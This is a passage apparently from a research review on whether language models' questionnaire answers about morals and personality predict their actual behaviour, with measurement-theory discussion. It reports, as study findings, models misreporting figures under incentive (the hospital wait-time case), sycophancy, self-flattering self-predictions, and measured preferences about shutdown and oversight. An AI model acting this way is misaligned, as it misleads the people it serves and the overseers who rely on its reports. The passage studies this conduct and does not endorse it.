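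Stronger evidence would start from the model's own decisions. A researcher could collect dilemmas in which the Assistant sometimes follows an official's instruction and sometimes questions it. Comparing its activations in the two cases, with the subject held constant, would give a direction for deferring rather than just for thinking about authority. The Assistant's position along that direction, before any intervention, should predict how often it defers in new tasks, such as writing a news article and sorting complaints against the police. Shifting its activations along the direction should change its decisions in both tasks and its questionnaire ratings, while leaving unrelated judgments mostly unchanged. If the direction worked for the news article but not for the complaints, the model's behavior in the two tasks would have separate causes. The toxic persona passes roughly this kind of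 test for gross misconduct, but the moral directions have so far passed only the questionnaire part.

### Training a character on purpose

Companies try to give their assistants lasting characters, though they publish few details. Maiya and colleagues built an open version of this training. They described each character in about ten first-person statements, had a larger model answer questions as that character, and trained smaller models to give answers like those rather than their original ones. Each small model then wrote descriptions of itself and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

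To avoid relying on self-descriptions, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge infer the model's choice from its reply. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Before training, the three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average. After all three had learned a "loving" character, the correlation was 0.87, so the training had removed much of the difference between them.

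The researchers also started conversations with a reply from the original model and asked the trained one to continue. A classifier recognized the trained character with a score of 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Without training on the model's own texts, the scores were 0.66 to 0.84. This is good evidence that training can change the default character and not just add a role on top of it. But most of the 11 characters were styles, such as sarcastic or poetic, and the traits in the ranking described manner more than moral priorities. One model both taught the characters and judged the traits, which could have inflated the results.

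Training can make a character firm in the traits it targets without changing the rest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b trained to favor certain cheeses and American companies. They almost always made the trained choice, and two of them also gave the reason they had been taught. Early stages of training reduced lying about factual questions, but after the final stage of reinforcement learning the rate of lying was close to its original level. Two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. A questionnaire about the trained preferences would have given very steady scores, but those scores would have been little help in predicting the model's honesty.

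Giving a model a new disposition may also take more training than restoring its usual one. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model became more cautious about risk only after more than about two million tokens of training, far more than the small set of examples that restored GPT-4o. The models and goals differ too much for a direct comparison, but the persona selection view would predict such a gap, since the network has already learned the ordinary Assistant character well.

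A consistent character is harder to maintain in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *OSPD* (2026) found that how well a role-play character lasts depends partly on the training method. After ordinary training on example dialogues, a consistency score fell from 82 at 10 turns to 60 at 60 turns. When the model learned from its own long conversations, where it had to recover from small lapses, the score fell only from 88 to 83. These scores measure whether a character still speaks and acts as described, so a character could keep its voice for all 60 turns while its moral judgments changed.

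## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

A company might want to know whether a model with a high authority score will defer to officials more often than other models do. Most studies of this kind of link use personality scores, and only a few use moral ones. They usually find that the scores predict little. But weak results have several possible causes, and some of the tests could not have detected the link this company cares about.

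### Abstract values and concrete wrongs

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* and then asked them to rate how wrong 68 acts were, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam. People who value a moral foundation in the questionnaire also tend to condemn violations of it. Each model answered fairly consistently within the questionnaire and within the list of acts, but its answers to the two contradicted each other.

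Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, although they doubt that "deception" accurately describes a model contradicting itself. The study tested the models' judgments, such as whether an act is "very wrong", rather than their conduct. Two models are also too few to show whether a higher fairness score goes with harsher judgments of cheating.

### *The Personality Illusion*

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared models' self-reports with their behavior in three steps. In the first step, six base models and their post-trained versions answered a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, across three system prompts and three temperatures.

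The post-trained models' self-reports showed more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism. Their answers also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The paper's introduction says variability fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60% to 66%.

The second step used 12 post-trained models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five measures of behavior. For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where turning over a bad card lost it points. For stereotyping, it matched names from two social groups with good and bad words. The two measures of honesty were whether its confidence in factual answers matched its accuracy, and whether it gave the same confidence on a second look. Sycophancy was how often the model switched its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again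 with a user's opposing opinion.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. That is more than the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the self-reports were probably not entirely unrelated to behavior. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, so using human psychology to predict the direction would have been little better than guessing.

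The exception was Qwen3 235B, whose associations ran in the human direction 82% of the time. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their margins of error included 50%, the rate expected by chance. If the true rate for all 12 models were 50%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would score clearly above it. But the larger models tended to score higher, so the link may strengthen with size.

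#### An agreeable persona

In the third step, Han and colleagues gave the models a persona that told them to be agreeable. They then used a regression to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt had contained the persona. Self-reported agreeableness on the questionnaire predicted this strongly, but the score on the sycophancy task barely predicted it. A rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same rise in the sycophancy score multiplied them by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03).

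The sycophancy result depended somewhat on how the researchers wrote the persona. Across three methods, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some values were significant. A persona with high self-regulation also changed the self-reports (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant relation to risk-taking (−0.14 to 0.20). Perhaps the agreeable persona made the models warmer in tone without changing their answers to the dilemmas. The task would not have measured a change in tone because it counted only switched answers.

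#### Are people the right standard?

Han and colleagues expected agreeable people to be more sycophantic, so it would count as a failure in their study if models that describe themselves as agreeable were reliably less sycophantic. A forecaster could use that pattern just as well. The more serious problem is that the direction of the relationship between self-description and behavior varied across traits, tasks and models.

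Some of the links between personality and behavior in people are also uncertain. The paper claims that agreeable people are more sycophantic, but the study it cites is, judging by its title, about agreeableness and the ability to understand other minds.

### Comparing runs and comparing models

Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, so their main analysis tests whether, for example, GPT-4o is more sycophantic under the settings where it reports more agreeableness. A buyer comparing models would instead want to know whether the models that report more agreeableness than others are also more sycophantic.

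Questionnaire scores can predict differences between models even when they don't predict differences between runs of the same model. For example, model A might rate its agreeableness at about 4.5 in every run and give in to users 60% of the time, while model B rates its agreeableness at about 3.0 and gives in 20% of the time. The small changes in each model's rating between runs are noise and predict nothing, but the model with the higher rating is still the more sycophantic one.

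If $x$ is the self-report and $y$ the behavior, the covariance over all runs of all models has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar x_m,\bar y_m) + \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x,y \mid m)\big]$$

The first part compares the averages of different models, and the second compares runs of the same model. A buyer needs the first, but the main analysis in *The Personality Illusion* estimates the second. Post-training also makes self-reports steadier, which leaves less variation between runs from which to measure a correlation. A model whose trait never varied would show none. Han and colleagues also report results for groups of models, and those results were just as inconsistent, but 12 models are few for judging the separate effects of six traits.

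#### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared 25 models with one another. To address the objection that human questionnaires ask about the wrong things, he wrote 300 items about habits on which chatbots are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. He used a statistical analysis to group 100 of the items into five traits, and each model's scores hardly changed from run to run.

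To measure behavior, Contreras collected the models' replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. Three language models rated every reply on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

| Trait | A high score means that the model | Correlation of self-report with human ratings (95% interval) | Correlation of human ratings with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
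| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgment | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings does not explain this, since a perfect questionnaire could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78, and after correcting for unreliability, the correlations remained near zero for every trait except verbosity. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, the trait raters agreed on most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but raters placed it slightly above average.

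With 25 models, the interval for each trait is wide, so a moderate link with boldness, for example, remains possible. The interval for the average is narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18, so the overall result is much firmer. None of the five traits is a moral concern, although deference comes fairly close.

The choice of judge can also change the result. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it rests on one uncorrected test. If the difference is real, studies that use a language model to score behavior may make questionnaires look more valid than they are.

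#### From statements to advice

A test can also fail because the questionnaire and the behavior are about different things. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) kept the two close by basing their test scenarios on questionnaire statements. They rewrote statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when angry became a recommendation that users do so. From each statement they produced scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions. Three people checked every scenario, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

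The researchers compared 25 models' ratings of the statements with their advice, using only scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rating of 3 out of 7 does not imply any particular percentage of impulsive advice, and the percentage depends on which scenarios the researchers include. The stronger evidence is that the self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

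The models' choices also varied little. Even when people were evenly split, ten models from different families agreed on an action more than 83% of the time on average. If models give nearly the same advice, a questionnaire can do little to help a buyer predict which one will advise differently.

### Values in everyday dilemmas

The models in Huang, Qin and colleagues' *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) were even more alike. The researchers used two language models to help write 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question had four options, each expressing a different Schwartz value. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, answered these questions and a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. Forty-seven people also completed the questionnaire and each answered a sample of the questions.

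Each respondent then had two profiles of ten values, one from the questionnaire and one from the choices. The profiles correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues conclude that in both groups, the values respondents profess differ from those they choose. The difference between the two correlations is little evidence that the gap is larger for models, because a single correlation of 0.32 over ten values has a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over the ten models narrows this interval only slightly because the models are very similar.

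The profiles based on choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. The average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. The profiles may be this similar because the options expressing some values were better advice than the others. The choices would then reflect the quality of the advice as well as the models' values. Unreliable answers are a less likely explanation, since rewording the prompt changed the choices much less than it changed the questionnaire scores.

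*Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, directly tests whether the moral values that models state match the actions they choose. It covers three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each of 616 scenarios, each model stated whether it agreed with a value and then chose an action. Without a persona, Gemma 2 2B contradicted itself in 62 scenarios and Qwen 2.5 3B in 480. In 477 of Qwen's contradictions, it disagreed with the value and then chose an action that supported it. Because nearly all of Qwen's contradictions run in the same direction, they look more like a response bias in one of the two tasks than a moral disposition.

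Lekkerkerker also prompted the models with 64 moral profiles, each rating every one of the six foundations in his version of the theory as high or low. Only 20% of the profiles reduced the contradictions in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 70% in Qwen. The models are too small to show how a commercial system would respond.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Questionnaire scores are general, so a stricter test is whether a model follows its own judgment of the specific situation it is in. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presented small open models with 248 scenarios, each in two separate requests. The model judged which option a person should choose in one request and chose as that person in the other.

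In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital receives a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for her job. OLMo-3 7B consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When asked to act as Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in a fifth of the scenarios that passed a screen based on its actions. The model reasoned before judging but chose with a single letter, so some of the gap between judgment and choice could come from answering quickly. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with versions of the scenarios that had no bonus or other pressure. The gap was smaller there, so quick answers alone cannot explain it. Thinking about the stakes before choosing also moved the choices back towards the model's judgment.

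Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen 2.5 7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B start from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from post-training. Models with the same pre-training can therefore differ in how well their judgments predict their choices, and a buyer would have to check each model separately.

Reasoning did not always lead to the more caring choice. In another set of scenarios, where obeying a written rule would harm someone who was not present, thinking about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule. Someone who had seen only the hospital scenario might have expected the opposite.

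In all these scenarios the models chose from a short list of options. Reblitz-Richardson also describes an earlier study in which nine models judged a dilemma, then acted in it by calling a software tool. The two choices differed in 47.6% of 351 pairs, but each choice was sampled only once, so some of those differences are due to chance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgment and action widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. Its evidence comes from stress tests with conflicting goals or social pressure, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary work.

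### When answers do carry over

Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that a personality assigned by a prompt appeared in both the model's test scores and its social media posts. *The Personality Illusion* found that assigned personas had almost no effect on sycophancy. The two results are compatible if a persona mainly affects behavior that its description covers. An instruction to be talkative applies directly to writing a post, but a model told to be agreeable could still either keep or change its answer to a moral dilemma.

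Part of Huang and colleagues' study supports this explanation. They named a value and asked four models to pick the option that expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When told instead to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, they did slightly worse, and the most affected model dropped by an average of 3.9%. The researchers call this resistance to role-play. But the assigned value still determined most of the choices, which matters more for predicting behavior.

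Ratings from a model with no assigned persona can predict its choices when both are about the same options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used 5,144 situations, some about everyday life and others about risks from AI. Each model rated the possible responses one at a time and later chose between pairs of them, with each pair shown in both orders. Of the 35 model set-ups, 17 gave usable data, and all 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The median set-up did so about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. For ten of the 17, the link between ratings and choices passed every statistical check.

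The models' ratings were less closely related to the answers they wrote themselves than to the choices they made. Chetvergov and colleagues estimated how each model ranked the ten Schwartz values in each task. The ranking from the ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from the choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking from the free answers. The lower figure is tentative because the software used to detect values in the text found none in many answers.

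In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. But when the model compared responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons, and when the model answered freely, it wrote about legal options and safety. A general authority score is even less specific to a particular decision than these ratings, so it would probably predict the model's choices less well.

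### Asking a model to forecast its own behavior

Questionnaires may fail because they ask about broad traits, and a model might answer more accurately if asked directly what it would do. Betley and colleagues argue in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models are aware of behaviors they have learned in training. But a newly trained behavior may be much easier for a model to describe than a small difference between itself and a rival model.

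In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested ordinary self-knowledge with nine behavioral evaluations, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and misconduct by agents. Their 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They used the sycophancy evaluation to test whether a model knows its own if-then pattern. They measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school subject, and then had the model predict the rate for each subject.

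| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
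| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no more useful for predicting its behavior than its answers about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself by name mostly made its predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate indicates harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

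Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies, including Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, in which stated preferences or values predicted behavior in particular settings. They note that such studies had no baseline that left out the model under test. Without one, a good prediction could come from what all assistants have in common. It would then help forecast how a typical assistant behaves, but not help a buyer choose between two of them.

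Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models became better at predicting that kind of behavior, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. The ability to describe a trained habit, as in Betley and colleagues' work, may therefore be narrow.

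Observing the models in new situations did not predict their behavior much better than asking them did. The researchers had a language model write new scenarios from the description of each evaluation, then tested the models on them. Behavior in the new scenarios correlated with behavior in the original evaluation at only 0.14 on average, although the correlation reached 0.56 for misconduct by agents. The new scenarios may have missed what the original ones measured, or the models' behavior may depend on details that the descriptions left out. Either way, when a questionnaire fails to predict a behavioral test, other samples of behavior may fail to predict it too.

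## How to tell a poor measurement from a missing profile

When a moral questionnaire fails to predict what models do, the models may have no moral profile, or they may have one that the questionnaire measures badly. Either way, the researcher finds a correlation near zero. To tell which is true, she needs a definition of measurement that doesn't depend on prediction, and a study in which the two explanations would lead to different results.

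### What it means to measure something

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. A thermometer meets both conditions, because soup has a temperature and hotter soup makes the reading rise.

For an authority score, the attribute would be the weight a model gives to authority. In Costa and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3 scored higher on authority than GPT-4.1. The scores are valid if the two models differ in that weight and the difference led DeepSeek V3 to choose higher numbers. They are not valid if neither model has such a weight, or if both do but choose their numbers for another reason, such as response bias.

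A valid test can still predict behavior badly. Suppose a model gives authority a lot of weight and its questionnaire score correctly reflects this, but an operator instructs it in the system prompt to challenge every official claim. The model will then show little deference in that job. Poor prediction alone therefore cannot show whether a profile is missing.

Good prediction does not prove validity either. The company that made a model accounted for nearly all the variation in Costa and colleagues' robustness scores. A list of company names would therefore predict those scores well without measuring anything. Borsboom makes a similar point in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. An IQ test may predict college grades, but it is supposed to measure intelligence, and grades can be observed without a test.

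The causal definition differs from mainstream test theory, which focuses more on how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A company that only wants to rank five models for one job could reasonably prefer the mainstream approach, since a score that ranks them correctly is useful whatever causes it. Causes matter more when the company wants to use the score for an untested job. There is reason to expect the ratings to predict behavior in the new job if one disposition produces both, whereas a mere correlation in last year's models might not hold in the next release.

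The definition also suggests testing a measure by changing the attribute and checking whether the score changes with it. In Borsboom's example, a researcher would have to know how to shift a man's attitude to the United Nations by just enough to raise his expected score on one item from 0.90 to 0.92. Psychologists rarely have that kind of control. Researchers can retrain or steer a language model, but so far they have run this kind of test convincingly only for gross misconduct.

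### How noise hides a real link

Random variation in either of two measurements weakens the correlation between them. If the errors in the two are independent, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Psychologists call this weakening attenuation.

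Suppose a researcher compares models' authority scores on a questionnaire with how often the models side with officials in a set of tasks. The true correlation is 0.6, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.25, and the behavioral measure's reliability is 0.64. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.4, so she should expect to observe a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Even if the true correlation were perfect, she should expect to observe only 0.4. She might conclude from the 0.24 that the questionnaire is nearly useless, although the true correlation is fairly strong.

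Running the formula backwards, by dividing 0.24 by 0.4, recovers the 0.6 but magnifies the sampling error by the same factor, so the corrected figure contains no more information about the models than the original. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.58. Dividing both ends by 0.4 gives an interval from −0.43 to 1.45, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation.

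Reading the corrected figure as the strength of a trait already assumes that the trait exists. The formula comes from classical test theory, in which a "true score" is the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions of the test. Borsboom points out that every test, by definition, measures its own true score, so a true score need not reflect any psychological attribute. If a model habitually picks numbers one point too high, its true score includes that extra point.

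A corrected correlation can therefore be high even if the models have no tendency to defer. Suppose some models favor high numbers on the questionnaire and also favor option B in the behavioral tasks, where B is the deferential choice. Their true scores on the two tests will correlate strongly because of response habits alone. High reliability does not rule this out, because the habits also produce consistent scores. Borsboom writes that someone who infers from a Cronbach's alpha above 0.80 that general intelligence exists has never tested that claim.

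The correction is safer when used to rule out noise as an explanation, as Contreras did with his self-report data. But reliability depends on what counts as a repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers are almost perfectly reliable when it receives the same prompt repeatedly at a low temperature, but their reliability across different tasks could be much lower. A researcher needs to measure these kinds of variation separately.

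### Splitting a score into its sources

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed a method for this, called generalizability theory, and published it in 1972. The researcher deliberately varies several conditions and estimates how much each contributes to the unwanted variation, instead of putting all of that variation into one error term.

For a language model, a simple version writes the score of model $m$ in context $c$ on its $r$-th sample as

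$$X_{mcr} = \mu + a_m + g_c + d_{mc} + e_{mcr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_m$ is how far the model tends to lie above or below it in every context. The term $g_c$ is the same shift that a context causes in all models, as when every model is more deferential in a school essay. The interaction $d_{mc}$ is the additional shift that a context causes in a particular model, and $e_{mcr}$ is the variation from resampling.

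A general moral profile would consist of the $a_m$ terms, one for each moral concern. To see how well a study can recover them, the researcher calculates the generalizability coefficient. With $n_c$ contexts and $n_r$ samples in each, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mc}^2}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_c\,n_r}}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$, $\sigma_{mc}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $a_m$, $d_{mc}$ and $e_{mcr}$. The coefficient is the share of the variation between models' average scores that would reappear with new contexts and new samples. It leaves out the shifts $g_c$ because they don't affect which model scores higher. Somebody who wants to know whether a model's score exceeds a fixed limit would have to add their variance to the error.

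Suppose the three variances are 0.04 for the model, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.10 for resampling.

| Contexts | Samples in each | Answers per model | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |

Asking the same question a thousand times in one context gives a lower coefficient than asking it once in each of ten contexts. Repeating the question averages out the resampling noise, but with only one context the interaction stays at 0.06 however many answers the researcher collects.

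Measuring behavior also introduces error, some of it from the model that judges the behavior. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the same theory to a safety benchmark in which three models judged 141 responses. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 44% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, while using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only a further 5%. As Messing stresses, these calculations concern reliability, so they cannot show which judge is right.

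#### A perfect average can still predict poorly

If the researcher in the example tested the models in enough contexts, she would eventually know each model's general level $a_m$ exactly. But a company would use the model in one particular context, where its true level also includes the interaction. Across models, the correlation between the general level and the level in that context is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mc}^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.10}} \approx 0.63$$

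So the average profile in this example is real, but even measured perfectly, it would explain only 40% of the differences between models in any one job. Ten answers from each model in the job itself would do much better, correlating with the models' true levels there at $\sqrt{0.10/0.11}$, or about 0.95.

#### When there is no average to find

If the 0.04 moves from the model component to the interaction, the variances become 0, 0.10 and 0.10. Models still differ from one another in every context, but a model that is deferential in one context is no more likely than any other to be deferential in the next. The generalizability coefficient stays at zero however many contexts the researcher adds, and averaging over more contexts only brings the models' averages closer to the same number.

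A study that uses only one context cannot distinguish this case from the original one. In both, the models' true levels in that context have a variance of 0.10, so ten samples per model will separate the models equally well. The difference appears only when the researcher tests the same models in a second context. The models' true levels in the two contexts would correlate at 0.40 in the original case and at zero in this one. Most published moral profiles come from a bare questionnaire prompt, which is one context, so they cannot show which case applies.

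Splitting the variance shows how much scores depend on context, but not whether they should, and more data cannot change that. Reversing the answer options and changing the task both add to the interaction variance, but only the score changes caused by a new task could reflect how the model weighs authority. The researcher has to decide in advance which changes should not affect the attribute, and vary those separately from the tasks.

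### What measured splits look like

Trhlik and colleagues made this kind of split in an appendix to their study of writing tasks. Nine models wrote on 100 topics, such as questions in law and physics, in five formats that matched the main experiments, including the news article and the Reddit post. Software rated the Big Five traits in each text, and the researchers subtracted from each rating the software's rating of a GPT-5.2 text on the same topic. They averaged the results over the 500 texts that each model wrote in each format and divided the variation in these averages into three shares.

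The last column of the table shows the model's share after excluding shifts common to all models. This is the model share divided by the sum of the model and interaction shares.

| Trait in the text | Model | Format | Interaction | Model share without common shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% | 69% |
| Conscientiousness | 50% | 31% | 19% | 72% |
| Extraversion | 50% | 34% | 16% | 76% |
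| Neuroticism | 42% | 43% | 14% | 75% |
| Openness | 37% | 49% | 14% | 73% |

Agreeableness appears to be the most trait-like of the five, since the model accounts for most of the variation and the format for very little. But it also has the largest interaction share, shown in the last column, which makes it the least consistent of the five across formats. That share matters more to a buyer who wants to know whether the most agreeable model in news articles will also be the most agreeable in school essays. The five interaction shares are close, and with only nine models their order could easily change.

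These shares don't measure how large the differences are. The average agreeableness scores for all models and formats lay within 0.7 percentage points of one another. The choice of model can account for 65% of the variation in agreeableness even if no reader would find one model's texts noticeably more agreeable than another's. Trhlik and colleagues conclude only that rankings of models on such traits are noisier than they look.

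Averaging 500 texts also removed most of the resampling noise, so the shares are a poor guide to how well one could predict a single text. Four of the nine models were from the Qwen family and three were from the Llama family. Two of the nine were base models, so some of the model share may reflect the difference between base and post-trained models. The traits were not moral ones, and the software may have responded to a model's vocabulary rather than to anything like a disposition. The table shows how to look for a profile, but it is weak evidence that models have a moral one.

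#### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured eight models' preferences over the same 15 outcomes in five ways. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as shutdown, criticism and human oversight. In one method, the model had to choose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted its own choice. In two more, Hung offered the model points for accepting an outcome and recorded how strong the outcome had to become before the model refused, giving the strength in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the last, he asked the model directly for an exchange rate. He repeated everything five times.

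Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models ranked the outcomes differently, and 88% of the variation in those differences depended on the method. When Hung ran the same analysis on simulated data in which the method made no difference, it attributed an average of 28% to the method by chance, and never more than 44%.

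The generalizability coefficient for a model's ranking was 0.35 with all five methods and five repetitions. With one method and one repetition, it would be 0.05. Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient from 0.35 to only 0.38, while doubling the methods would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods.

This does not show that the models lack preferences, because the methods disagreed even about the average ranking over all eight models. Forced choices and self-predictions gave nearly identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), but the forced-choice ranking correlated at only 0.01 with the ranking from the numerical version of the points task and at −0.29 with that from the verbal version. Methods that disagree this much are probably not all measuring the same attribute, which points to poor measurement. Hung also acknowledges that the negative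 correlation could come from a mistake in his wording of the verbal version.

The answer may differ from one attribute to another. In Hung's study, the models' order on human oversight stayed much the same across methods, with a coefficient of 0.89. For weight deletion, memory, computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, the estimated consistent difference between models was zero. The 0.89 is probably too high, because it is the highest of 15 results and comes from only five models. But a model could plausibly have a consistent attitude to oversight, which companies train deliberately, and no consistent attitude to losing its memory. A moral profile could likewise be consistent for one foundation, such as care, and not for another, such as authority. The study was an independent project for a short research event, and nobody appears to have run a similar one on moral foundations.

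### Differences between models and changes within one

A questionnaire can work well for comparing respondents and still misrepresent how any one of them changes. Suppose three models average 2, 3 and 4 respectively on authority, and the same on loyalty. The two scores correlate perfectly across the models, so a researcher may combine them into a single scale of deference to the group.

Suppose also that writing a news article raises every model's authority score by half a point and lowers its loyalty score by half a point, while writing a speech for a football club does the opposite. These changes cancel out in the combined score, which is the same for both tasks. The combined score therefore ranks the three models correctly but doesn't show how each one changes between tasks.

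Wormley and colleagues' results on the moral foundations describe how differences between people are structured. They don't imply that one person's mind contains five separate settings, or that her answers to the authority items will rise and fall together from week to week. Borsboom argues that some psychological dimensions may apply only to differences between people. Psychologists could still measure those differences, but they couldn't use the dimension to explain changes within one person.

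Language models have more kinds of variation to confuse: differences between models, between characters played by one model, and between tasks performed by the default character. Serapio-García and colleagues validated their personality tests on characters that each model played. That result does not show that GPT-4o and Llama differ along the same dimensions, or that GPT-4o's default character varies along them when it switches from giving legal advice to writing a news article.

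A forecaster should therefore validate a score on the kind of variation she wants to predict. Evidence that higher-scoring models defer more can help her choose a vendor, but it won't help her predict how a new system prompt will affect a model she already uses.

### Matching results to explanations

The table lists five patterns that a careful study could find, assuming its contexts include real decisions as well as ratings. Stable ratings alone would predict only further ratings.

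| Pattern in the results | Test that would reveal it | Verdict | What one could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores vary only under resampling | Repeat each prompt many times in several wordings and tasks | The model has a general profile, and single answers are noisy | Average conduct in similar new tasks, but not one particular answer |
| Scores follow the keying of the items or the position of the options | Add reverse-keyed items and swap the options | The test mainly measures a response bias, and a profile may or may not exist | Answers to other questions in the same format |
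| Scores shift under personas, but the default is stable | Remove the persona, then test the default after unrelated conversations and in several tasks | The default character has a profile | Conduct when no persona is in use |
| Scores differ between tasks in the same way each time | Test each type of task again with new prompts | The model has an if-then profile that one average would miss | Conduct in the types of task tested |
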